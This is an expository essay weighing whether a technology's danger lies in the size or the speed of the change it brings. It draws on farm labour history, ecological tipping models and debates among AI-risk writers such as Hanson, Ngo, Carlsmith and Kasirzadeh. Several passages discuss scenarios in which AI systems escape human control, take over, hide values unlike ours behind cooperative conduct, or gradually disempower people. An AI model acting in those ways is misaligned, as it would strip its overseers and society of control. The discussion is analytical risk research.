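# Size of impact or speed of change: what makes a new technology dangerous

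## The question and its terms

People who assess the risks of a new technology disagree about whether the danger comes from the size of the changes it brings or the speed at which they arrive. American farming changed greatly but slowly. In *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005) put the share of the workforce in agriculture at 41 per cent in 1900 and 1.9 per cent in 2000. The share fell by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a year, slowly enough for much of the adjustment to happen between generations, as children took up different work from their parents. Families who stayed on the land had time to find second incomes. About 30 per cent of farmers worked off the farm in 1930, and by 2002, 93 per cent of farm households had off-farm income.

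If the same fall had taken ten years, nearly four workers in every hundred would have had to leave farming each year, many of them in mid-career, and the towns would have needed to provide jobs, houses and schools for them ten times as fast. The share of farmers at the end would have been the same. The dispute is about whether the country would have been in the same condition in other respects.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the science, technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They point out that if every process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner and turn out the same way. The difficulty comes from whatever fails to speed up,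 such as human thinking and learning, or the fixed schedules of institutions. They therefore also imagine technology moving at its ordinary pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that a faster century would bring difficulties of its own, not that it would be worse overall.

One view is that a technology with very large effects warrants concern because of their size. A common reply is that slow changes also add up to large ones, so size does not distinguish one technology from another and slowness is not reassuring. A third view is that the danger depends on how fast change comes compared with how fast society can adapt to it. A separate claim is that going faster can make the world safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and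 may well be high.

### The terms

*Impact size* is how different the world ends up because of a technology, compared with a stated alternative. A new bridge saves a commuter forty minutes a day if the alternative is the old ferry, but no time if the alternative is a tunnel that would have opened the same year. People who expect AI to have enormous effects often leave the alternative unstated. *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) includes this objection. It is part of a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts of arguments about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.

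*Rate of change* is how much changes per unit of time. A £300 rent increase spread over ten years and a £300 increase next month differ only in rate. The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. In the farming figures, agriculture's share of the workforce fell by about 0.65 percentage points a year between 1900 and 1930 and by about 0.48 points a year between 1945 and 1970, which makes the early decline look faster. But as a proportion of the share remaining in farming, the early decline was about 2 per cent a year and the post-war decline was more than 5 per cent. The first measure would matter more to a city taking in former farmers, and the second to a farming village.

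*Adaptive capacity* is society's ability to notice a change, choose a response and carry it out. Being able to carry out a response isn't enough. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* uses stopping distances to make the point that perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. Climate researchers use the term more broadly. The glossary in *Annex I* from the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, applies it to institutions, people and other organisms. For AI, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a repeating cycle: society identifies and assesses the risks, works out and compares possible responses, then implements some of them and measures whether they worked. They call the capacity to do this "resilience". Adaptation in their sense changes the conditions around a technology, not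 the technology itself or how widely it spreads. For example, speed limits and road safety campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths without stopping people from driving.

*Adaptation time* is how long a person, system or society takes to close most of the gap that a change has opened, and *lag* is the size of that gap at a given moment. A body clock, for example, shifts by about an hour a day, so a traveller who flies across eight time zones needs about a week to adapt. The lag on the third morning is the number of hours by which the traveller's body clock still differs from local time. Someone who crosses the same eight zones by ship over ten days arrives with hardly any lag, although the total shift is the same.

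Societies can take far longer than a week to respond. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades to arrive after people widely understood the harm, which suggests that people noticed the harm faster than they acted on it. AI law is a current example of lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rules that require risk management for systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers have since found ways to improve a system by using more computing when it runs, so such thresholds may now measure the wrong thing.

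Lag does not necessarily grow when changes arrive at intervals shorter than the time society needs to respond to each one. A planning office that receives one application a month and takes three months to decide it will have about three pending at any time, and the backlog will stay at three as long as the office issues one decision a month. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point about AI. Even if consequential new capabilities arrive at intervals shorter than the time needed to assess and answer them, the gap between capability and control is not necessarily widening, because that also depends on the size of each change, existing safety margins and how well the improvements in control work. The gap widens when capability rises faster than control, which has to be checked separately.

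A *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. *Cumulative risk* is the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the whole period considered. For a driver, the hazard rate is the chance of a first serious crash this year, and the cumulative risk is the chance of having one at some point in a lifetime of driving.

A higher hazard rate can go with a lower cumulative risk. A constant hazard of 1 per cent a year for fifty years gives an area under the hazard curve of 0.5, which is the rate multiplied by the time. The chance of getting through the period is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus that area, here about 61 per cent, so the cumulative risk is about 39 per cent. A hazard five times as high that lasts only five years has an area of 0.25 and a cumulative risk of about 22 per cent. The shorter period is therefore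 safer overall, provided the danger does end after five years and the alternative is fifty years at 1 per cent. Much of the case for speed depends on whether those conditions hold, and on whether the risk comes from staying in a dangerous state (state risk) or from moving between states (transition risk). An earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses "cumulative risk" for the area itself, but here it always means the probability.

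### Destination, passage and effort

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions: how bad the world will be after the change, how dangerous the transition will be, and where effort would do the most good. In the farming case, few people now object to an economy with 2 per cent of its workers on the land, though many would have objected if the change had taken only ten years.

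In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes the fear of where change will lead from the fear of a sudden transition. The first is that technical and social change, if it continues indefinitely, will take civilisation somewhere we would not want to be. The second is that AI will come to dominate the economy fairly suddenly, and that people who own neither AIs nor the things AIs need will lose most of their wealth and their ability to earn a living. Hanson suggests covering the sudden transition with insurance that pays out only if AI has abruptly taken most jobs. This insurance would not help someone who objects to living in a world run by machines. Meeting that objection would require some way to control change worldwide, which Hanson thinks may be worth considering but regards as a question much older than AI.

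In an earlier post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that the future will look strange even without AI. Human cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and he expects the pace of both to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon hold values quite unlike ours. Someone can accept all of this and still think the problem is the speed of change rather than its size. Hanson's scenario includes both large and rapid change, since it allows for a decade with as much cultural change as a thousand years would bring at today's rate.

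How much effort to spend now is also a separate question. In an interview with AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that anything with big effects deserves a fair bit of work at some point, but said the right time was probably not yet. Someone can believe the stakes are huge and still think that work done now is largely wasted, for instance because nobody yet knows what the systems will look like. A modest risk, on the other hand, can deserve work now if an easy remedy will stop being available next year.

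### What "matters more" can mean

Three different factors could each be called the one that matters most in a town's road deaths. The driver's age may predict crashes better than anything else on an insurer's form. Lowering speeds may reduce deaths more than any other single change. The council can't change anyone's age and has trouble enforcing a speed limit, but it can rebuild one bad bend.

The claim that speed matters more than size, or the reverse, can mean that one factor predicts harm better, that changing it alters the risk more, or that it is easier to influence. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. How well a factor predicts harm depends on how much it varied among past technologies. If those technologies differed greatly in their eventual effects but spread at similar speeds, size would predict harm better, even if a tenfold increase in speed would do far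 more damage than a tenfold increase in size.

Varying only size or only speed also takes some care. Over a fixed period, a larger change is also a faster one, so comparing a big ten-year change with a small one tests size and speed together. Isolating speed requires keeping the total change the same and shortening the time, as with the farmers.

A faster change may be easier to influence. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo's guess that AI will develop faster than the industrial revolution did, that power will therefore be more concentrated during the transition, and that this will make AI's long-term effects easier to steer. If Ngo is right, a fast change could be both easier to influence and more dangerous, because concentrated power is itself a danger.

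### Where the argument has taken place

Most of the explicit argument is about AI and the long-term future. AI Impacts lists "large impacts" and "loss of control via speed" as separate arguments for existential risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning and found a pattern among five pessimistic speakers, in which disruption reaches jobs and skills quickly, retraining and other institutions are slower, and displaced workers have nowhere to go. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) treats slow change as a danger too, distinguishing a decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions build up over time.

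Economists approach the question through the costs of adjustment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), on AI that speeds up its own development, calls it only "plausible" that the costs of a transition rise with its speed, and suggests that regulators, courts and democratic procedures may fall behind. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons for expanding a technology slowly. Society has more time to learn whether the technology is harmful, and more time to reduce the harm through new laws or technical work such as vaccines and AI safety research. Only the second reason could still apply if we already knew exactly how dangerous the technology was.

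Earth scientists and ecologists have the most exact version of the speed claim. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, used a simple model of the climate's energy balance to show that a fast enough change in conditions can push a system out of its stable state, even without a random shock and while that state still exists. This is called rate-induced tipping. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) distinguishes between a critical level, which is dangerous to pass at any speed, and a critical rate, above which a system can no longer keep up. A system may have either. van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, found a critical rate in a model of cyanobacteria. From some starting conditions, the population collapsed only if stress rose fast enough.

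These models describe climate and organisms, so applying their result to parliaments or labour markets requires a further argument. Abbott, Heggerud and colleagues (2024), in *When and why ecological systems respond to the rate*, trace the effect to a general property of ecological systems, which cannot respond instantly to changes around them. In *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, the speed of the response matters as much as the speed of the change. The modelled ecosystem survived when stress rose slowly and the organisms evolved quickly, but collapsed at the same final level of stress when stress rose quickly and they evolved slowly.

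## The view that large effects are reason enough for concern

The simplest reason to worry about a technology is that its effects will be large. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good), Ben Garfinkel applied this reasoning to AI and called it the "AI is a big deal" argument. Its premises are that effects on future generations matter most, that technology will probably make the future very different from the present, and that AI stands out among the technologies likely to cause especially large changes. The conclusion is that working on AI is a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel found the premises largely convincing but doubted that the conclusion followed from them.

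A few months later, Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) described a weak and a strong version of this argument. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. In the weak version, AGI will transform the economy at least as much as industrialisation did, and so will affect the long-term future. In the strong version, AGI will leave humans as the second most intelligent species. Humans control much of the world because of their intelligence, so much more intelligent entities will end up controlling our future unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it, which Ngo said nobody had yet done. The weak version could be true even if humans stayed firmly in control, so it relies more purely on the size of the effects. AI Impacts lists the strong version separately, as the "second species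 argument".

In 2021 AI Impacts set out the argument in five steps. AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments, so it is more likely to alter humanity's long-term course. Developments with large effects on the future are more likely to be worth influencing, all else equal. Some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI looks tractable at present. So AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) gives the argument in two steps: AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks.

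Whether a technology is worth trying to influence is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A charity with money for one hospital should think hard about where to put it, even if none of the possible sites would be a disaster. A large asteroid heading for Earth would be a terrible risk, but there would be little point in trying to deflect it if nobody had the means. AI could be worth influencing for the same reason as the hospital's location, which is that some good outcomes would be better than others. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) lists the elimination of all disease among the possible lasting effects, alongside global catastrophe and a totalitarian regime that persists for an extremely long time. Someone who expected only the good effects would still want to shape how they came about. Even so, AI Impacts files the five-step version of the argument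 under existential risk, and its longer page on the argument still had those five steps after an edit in August 2024.

### A wider spread of outcomes

The two-step version needs a reason why large impacts would make large risks more likely. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* offers one in a caption to a picture of replicas of Columbus's ships: events with large consequences for many aspects of life are arguably more likely to have catastrophic ones. The best way to develop this reason is to look at the range of possible outcomes as well as the average.

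Suppose we could score a technology's effect on the world, where zero means no change and anything below minus 30 is a disaster. Suppose also that the possible scores follow a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely they spread, and about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.

| Technology | Average effect | Standard deviation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
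| Modest | +10 | 10 | about 0.003% |
| Three times as large | +30 | 30 | about 2.3% |
| Ten times as large | +100 | 100 | about 9.7% |
| Three times as large on average, equally predictable | +30 | 10 | about one in a billion |

Tripling both the average effect and the standard deviation triples the expected benefit, but it also makes disaster about 700 times as likely. With a standard deviation of 30, the average effect would have to rise to +90 to bring the risk back to its original level.

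In the last row, where the average rises and the spread stays the same, the larger technology is much safer than the modest one. This is the weak point of the argument, because size raises the risk only if uncertainty grows with it. Even if the average and the spread keep growing in proportion, the chance of disaster approaches about 16 per cent but never passes it, because 16 per cent is the chance that the technology does more harm than good. The exact figures depend on the bell curve, and a distribution with more weight at the extremes would give different ones.

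AI researchers seem to think the range of possible outcomes is wide. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), about 68 per cent of respondents thought the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task were more likely to be good than bad. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and more than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. Across all respondents, the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. These are opinions about a single technology, so they can't establish that larger effects generally come with a wider range of possible outcomes.

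The spread of outcomes may also be lopsided. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts and experienced forecasters estimated how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Panelists who gave higher estimates argued that rapid AI progress widens the range of political outcomes and adds most of the extra probability at the less democratic end. If they are right, a symmetrical curve like the one in the table understates the danger.

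A second reason to worry about size is that very large changes have few precedents. For a technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, the obvious comparisons are the industrial revolution itself and the spread of farming. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After two cases without a catastrophe, it gives a one in four chance of one in the next case; after a hundred, it gives about 1 per cent. With only two cases, nearly all of the one in four figure comes from the starting assumption, so it is not a serious estimate of the risk.

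*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* points out that a favourable verdict on the agricultural and industrial revolutions leaves out immense harms that lasted for generations. Someone who compares AI with the industrial revolution to reassure people is therefore predicting a good deal of suffering along the way. That suffering would still be far short of extinction, which neither revolution came close to causing.

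Mistakes also do more harm when more is at stake. It is worth spending up to £10 to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing £1,000, and up to £10,000 to remove the same chance of losing £1 million. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen makes a similar point about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks the basic danger is the power it would confer, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, rather than the chance that it escapes control. Perfectly obedient systems would not remove that danger, because some of the people giving the orders would be reckless or malicious.

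### Which development, compared with what

Expert opinion on the size of AI's effects has moved towards the argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank as a technology of the century, like electricity, a 24 per cent chance that it would be a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that its impact would be comparable with the rise of humans. Among experts who answered both times the question was asked, nine months apart, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Electricity is an 8 on the scale.

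AI Impacts uses electricity as an example against the argument. Continuing to produce the world's electricity has an enormous impact compared with stopping, but nobody concludes that power companies are an existential risk. AI, like electricity supply, is a large bundle of things, and a large enough bundle of almost anything will have large effects. On its 2021 page, AI Impacts asks whether modern science or the survival of global agriculture for another year counts as one development, and why anyone should treat AI as a unit instead of looking at one improvement to one algorithm.

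Splitting the bundle does not reduce the total danger, however. If AI carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a thousand separate improvements contribute equally to it, each one accounts for about 0.005 percentage points, and the total is still 5 per cent. The bundling problem therefore weakens the claim that AI is risky less than it weakens the claim that AI is *especially* worth influencing, since whoever draws up the list of developments can change the ranking by lumping or splitting entries. A sensible way to choose the bundle is to group whatever a single decision could affect. Large AI systems fit this test because a government can write a rule that covers all of them, whereas it can't make a decision about "modern science".

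The last row of the table gives a different answer to the electricity example. People have run power grids for more than a century and know fairly well what another year of electricity will bring, so the range of likely outcomes is narrow even though the effect is huge. This answer saves the argument by changing the cause for concern from a large effect to a large effect that nobody can predict well. A forecaster who expects AI's effect to be as large as electricity's has therefore not yet given a reason to fear extinction.

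AI Impacts also objects that the argument's comparison world is unstated. AI might have a large impact compared with a world that has no AI or one that never changes, but both worlds are so unlikely that it is hard to see why they should guide decisions. If one company declines to build a system and a rival builds a similar one six months later, the first company's decision has changed only the date and perhaps some details of the design. The decision could therefore have a small impact, even if AI transforms the world.

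One reply is that we can recognise a danger without comparing it with anything. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe on the world's present path would be alarming whatever the alternatives. But deciding what to do about it does require a comparison, and it is most useful to compare the present path with one that somebody could bring about, such as one with stricter testing or a later release.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared slow and rapid AI progress, which is more realistic than a comparison with a world without AI. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer was 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. These estimates don't separate the effect of size from that of speed, because the scenarios differ in both. By 2030, AI is a capable assistant in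 the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In explaining their answers, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

### Small acts with large effects

If large effects are a reason for concern, ordinary life should concern us too. AI Impacts remarks that by this reasoning perhaps we should never leave the house, because of the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance eventually changes the weather far away.

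*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) develops this thought in detail. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so the trip may well change which children some couples have. Those children grow up to cause some fatal road accidents and prevent others, and they affect who exists in later generations. Many people also believe that causing harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. Together, these claims seem to require us to stay at home and do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen present this conclusion as a problem for the belief about harm, not as a recommendation.

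Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the remote effects of a small act neither fade away nor cancel out. They do not fade because the number of people whose existence depends on the act keeps growing. They do not cancel out because independent good and bad effects add up like the steps of a random walk, in which a hundred times as many steps typically leave the walker about ten times as far from the start. But nobody has any reason to think the shopper is more likely to cause disasters by driving than by staying in. Each unforeseeable harm is as likely to follow from one choice as from the other, so it does not affect which choice is better in expectation.

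The same answer does not work for AI, because we can say something about how its effects would come about. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) uses a distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. An insensitive cause would still have its effect if many other things were different. A light switch, for example, turns on the lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. A sensitive cause has its effect only because countless other details also fall into place. If a child's parents met because someone helped an old lady across the road, that act is a sensitive cause of the child's existence. AI's main expected effects are more like the lamp turning on. If machines can do most office work cheaply, employers will use them whichever company develops them first. The argument from size should therefore count only effects that would still occur if many circumstances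 were different, which rules out those of the trip to the supermarket.

Large, dependable effects give us reason to think that our choices matter, but they don't show which choice is better. Friederich points out that several reliable causes can pull in opposite directions, which makes the overall result hard to predict. A company that tries to make AI safer by staying ahead of less careful rivals might build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. Cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more attractive by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate.

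### Size and leverage

Garfinkel's own objection was that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone an opportunity to improve the distant future. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well and hoped to have a lasting, foreseeable effect on the world of today. It isn't clear that he could have done much, and the same goes for people who worked early on the wheel, steel or electricity. Garfinkel argued that someone trying to improve the distant future needs leverage, which requires an outcome that could go either way, is likely to last once settled, and has a direction people can foresee.

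The value of an effort is roughly the amount at stake multiplied by how far the effort shifts the odds. Suppose one problem has 100 units at stake and a year's work shifts the odds by one in a million, while another has 10 units at stake and the same work shifts them by one in ten thousand. The smaller problem is ten times as good a use of the year. AI Impacts raises the same objection to its own five-step version of the argument, which mentions tractability only as a possible exception. It notes that thinking about scale is a good way to avoid spending half an hour choosing jam, but a poor way to decide between working on AI and working on better institutions, because both are vaguely big and one person's effect on either is likely to be tiny.

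The objection counts heavily against the claim that AI is worth influencing, and those who reply to it try to show that AI differs from steam. It does not weaken the claim that AI is dangerous. If industrialisation had been about to kill everyone, it would have been dangerous even though the Englishman could do nothing about it.

One reader of Garfinkel's transcript argued that nobody could have got far with a triangular wheel, whereas many different kinds of AI could become powerful. The difficulty of switching might then keep an early design in place. Friederich considers two ways people today might have leverage that a medieval peasant lacked. The risk of human extinction may be unusually high now, or AI may soon fix the values that govern civilisation for millions of years. Friederich doesn't try to settle whether either is true. In 2018, Garfinkel still thought AI a promising area because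 there were at least plausible ways for work on it to make a lasting difference, which he thought was more than most areas could offer. He added that very few people, probably fewer than a hundred, were doing that work.

Ngo replied with a guess that AI's speed will concentrate power and so make its long-term effects easier to influence. He put this in brackets after the weak version, but it is important because the five-step version requires AI's effects to be tractable as well as large, and Ngo's case for tractability rests on speed. Garfinkel relied on speed in the same way when an audience member suggested that AI, as a problem-solving machine, might be inherently different from steam. He answered that the strongest reason to think so was that people might eventually hand control to machines and be unable to take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long period, but said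 that if the handover took a thousand years, he would not be optimistic that work done today could shape it.

In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a response to a report by Ngo, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished two claims. The first is that history will at some point mainly be the story of what AI systems do, and that the result will probably not be what today's readers want. MacAskill found this fairly uncontroversial and thought it enough to justify far more attention to AI than the world was giving it. The second, more demanding claim adds, among other things, that the transition will come within our lifetimes, that it will be fast, and that we can affect it in lasting ways. MacAskill considered each of these additions highly controversial and thought that decisions about priorities depended on them. Like Ngo, he also thought that our ability to influence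 the outcome depends on the speed of the change. If one system quickly became more powerful than all the others combined, changing its goals beforehand would matter enormously. If many generations of AI gradually took over the economy, it would be much harder to alter the outcome in a predictable way.

Ngo replied that he was defending only the less demanding claim and did not want it to depend on a transition that took less than a month. He thought a transition of less than a decade was fairly plausible, and that his arguments would hold about equally well for a month or a decade. Even a decade would be very fast compared with the industrial revolution, which took generations.

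## The reply that slow changes add up to large ones

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year hardly seems to change from one year to the next. But it doubles in 35 years, and reaches about 7 times its starting size in a century and about 52 times in two centuries. At 4 per cent a year, it would reach about 50 times its starting size in one century. The faster economy gets to nearly the same size a hundred years sooner, so anyone alarmed by the size of the change should be alarmed by both economies.

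People have drawn two opposite lessons from this. Some worry less about AI, because they think every long stretch of history leads somewhere huge and strange, so AI isn't special in doing so. Others worry more about slow change, because a society could reach a terrible end by steps too small to make anyone stop. Both lessons assume that the change keeps going in the same direction, but many changes slow down or stop. A child who grows six centimetres a year stops growing by adulthood, and the fall in farming's share of American jobs had to slow as that share approached zero.

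### Hanson's argument that AI is acceleration

Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for the first lesson. In his 2023 post on the fear of AI, he starts from the long record of cultural change and the expected fiftyfold rise in its pace, and assumes that human culture is very malleable. At fifty times today's pace, two years would bring as much change as a century does now. Even if nobody built advanced AI, our descendants would then be "unaligned", the term AI safety researchers use for machines whose values differ from ours. Some of us might live to come into conflict with these descendants, who would be stronger than we are.

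Hanson then compared this future with the most dramatic AI scenario, in which a single system rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He saw three main differences: the descendants in the AI scenario are machines, the change comes much faster (implausibly fast, in his view), and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it no longer needs.

By 2026 he was focusing almost entirely on speed. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that most of people's issues with AI are issues with the future, "except that AI might accelerate the schedule". One of his seven examples is wages. Over the past thousand years, wealth has grown much faster than population, so people have become richer. Hanson expects this to end once someone finds a way to grow the population faster, and making more AIs is an easy way to do that. When AIs can do nearly all human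 work, wages should fall to the cost of running an AI, which is well below what a person needs to live. Another example is power. Descendants have always become more capable than their ancestors and adopted different values, even when the ancestors disapproved, and he expects AIs to do the same. In a note added on 21 February, he concluded that if he is right, there is less point in thinking about AI in particular.

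The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the same changes were coming anyway. In the wages example, Hanson mentions "ems", human minds copied into computers, as the alternative to AI. Most people who fear that machines will take all the jobs would fear ems too. A future without AI or ems might still bring very low wages eventually, but that would need a separate argument.

### How much this concedes to the case for speed

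If AI mainly makes large changes happen sooner, anyone who accepts Hanson's argument has good reason to ask how much sooner. Speed makes several of his examples harmful, or more harmful. His proposed insurance against sudden job losses makes sense if the change will take ten years but is pointless if it will take two hundred. Conflict with descendants whose values have changed also depends on timing, because people have to live long enough to meet those descendants.

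His last example comes closest to the view that speed relative to adaptation is what counts, because it claims that cultural change has outrun the process that used to correct it. Hanson argues that until a few centuries ago most cultures suited their circumstances, because there were many of them, they competed hard, they resisted change and their surroundings changed slowly. Since then, variety and competition have fallen and change has sped up, so he thinks that customs outside work, such as those in parenting, friendship and government, are drifting into forms that serve people badly.

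Hanson's case for leaving AI risk until later also depends on speed. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* describes a future in which many suppliers compete, AI's abilities grow no faster than customers can put them to use, and people mostly deal with problems as they appear. A taxi firm would soon notice if its scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, and would replace it. Owners already have ways to handle managers who stop obeying them, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. Hanson also argues that because people have usually learned to control a system by seeing in detail how it works, money invested now will pay for more useful analysis later. He asks why anyone should expect AI to advance in much bigger jumps than earlier technologies did. Someone who does expect such jumps could still worry about AI while accepting the rest of his reasoning.

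Hanson does not concede that slowing AI would lead to a better outcome. He thinks values that differ from ours by a thousand years of change would be alien whether that change took ten years or a thousand. Since big changes can happen without AI, he recommends that people who dislike that prospect try to limit change in general. But hastening an outcome can be harmful even if the outcome would happen anyway. Everyone dies eventually, yet a poison that brings death forward by forty years is still a serious matter, and its victims can object to it without campaigning against mortality in general.

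A technology that brings a set of changes forward by fifty years has an enormous impact on the world fifty years from now, compared with the alternative in which they come later, but it may have almost none on the world in a thousand years. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against people whose main concern is the distant future than against people who worry about those now alive.

### Whether changed human values and AI values are comparable

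The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's argument in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means treating it with the suspicion people show towards outsiders. As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge, these people think AIs are more likely than future humans to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future with almost nothing of value in it. Hanson denies both, so he sees the extra fear of AI as prejudice in favour of one's own group. In support, he argues that AIs will be more like us, and future humans less like us, than the worriers expect.

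Carlsmith thinks the first half needs more argument. Companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy, but it doesn't follow that the AIs will have values like ours. A con man can fit into a firm until he has access to its money. Hanson also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts this would work if AIs held most of the hard power. If Carlsmith is right, AI differs from other kinds of change in its outcome as well as its speed.

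The half about future humans interests him more. He suspects Hanson overestimates how much the modern world would horrify the ancient Greeks once they had thought about it. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, its abolition was an improvement by Aristotle's own standards. So earlier people would, after reflection, have accepted some of the changes in values that came later. Hanson, however, thinks competition and chance have driven most changes in values, and that reasoning has had little influence.

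Carlsmith then grants this for the sake of argument and draws the opposite conclusion. If human values would drift until our descendants built a world that we would find worthless even after fully understanding it, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer human values as well as AI, and no reason to worry less about AI. We are glad the Greeks didn't fix our values for us, but that doesn't answer the argument, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with, including people whose values are terrible. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what later generations value, and he credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

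A reader of the essay thought it had missed Hanson's further argument that AIs won't necessarily unite against humans. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as a side. This makes a coordinated takeover less likely, but it matters less for slower dangers, which need no coordination.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The arithmetic also shows that a disaster can arrive without any moment that calls for a response. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts this accumulative kind of catastrophe with a decisive kind, which is a single abrupt event. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

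A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system that can reach nearly every part of society and gains power without any effective check. An accumulative catastrophe instead starts with many ordinary systems, each damaging its own area. The damage spreads through particular connections, as when manipulated news makes people distrust the government, and each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next.

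Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which most household devices are online and AI assistants run much of daily life. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights have all been getting worse for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthy society could survive the blackout, but this one is already too weakened to. Unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments are too busy with problems at home to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

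However, parts of this supposedly slow scenario are fast. In it, automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs by 2040, too quickly for workers to move into other jobs. About the same share of the American workforce left farming, but over the whole twentieth century. The scenario's ending is also fast. The scenario is good evidence that a catastrophe need not come from a single superintelligent machine, but it doesn't show that slow change is as dangerous as fast change.

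Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly disruption can spread, but the world largely recovered, so it is weaker evidence for a collapse that can't be reversed. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that their complexity is a reason to monitor them. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. She favours centralised controls, like those on nuclear weapons, for decisive risks.

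### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a blackout or other trigger. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need soldiers. States also need taxpayers, so a government that lets its workforce starve will soon be short of money.

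The process begins when AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more kinds of work. Nobody has to intend harm. An employer who keeps human staff out of kindness loses business to one who doesn't, and an official who insists on reading every file falls behind one who lets a machine decide. As people lose their wages, they also lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which helps shape what they want.

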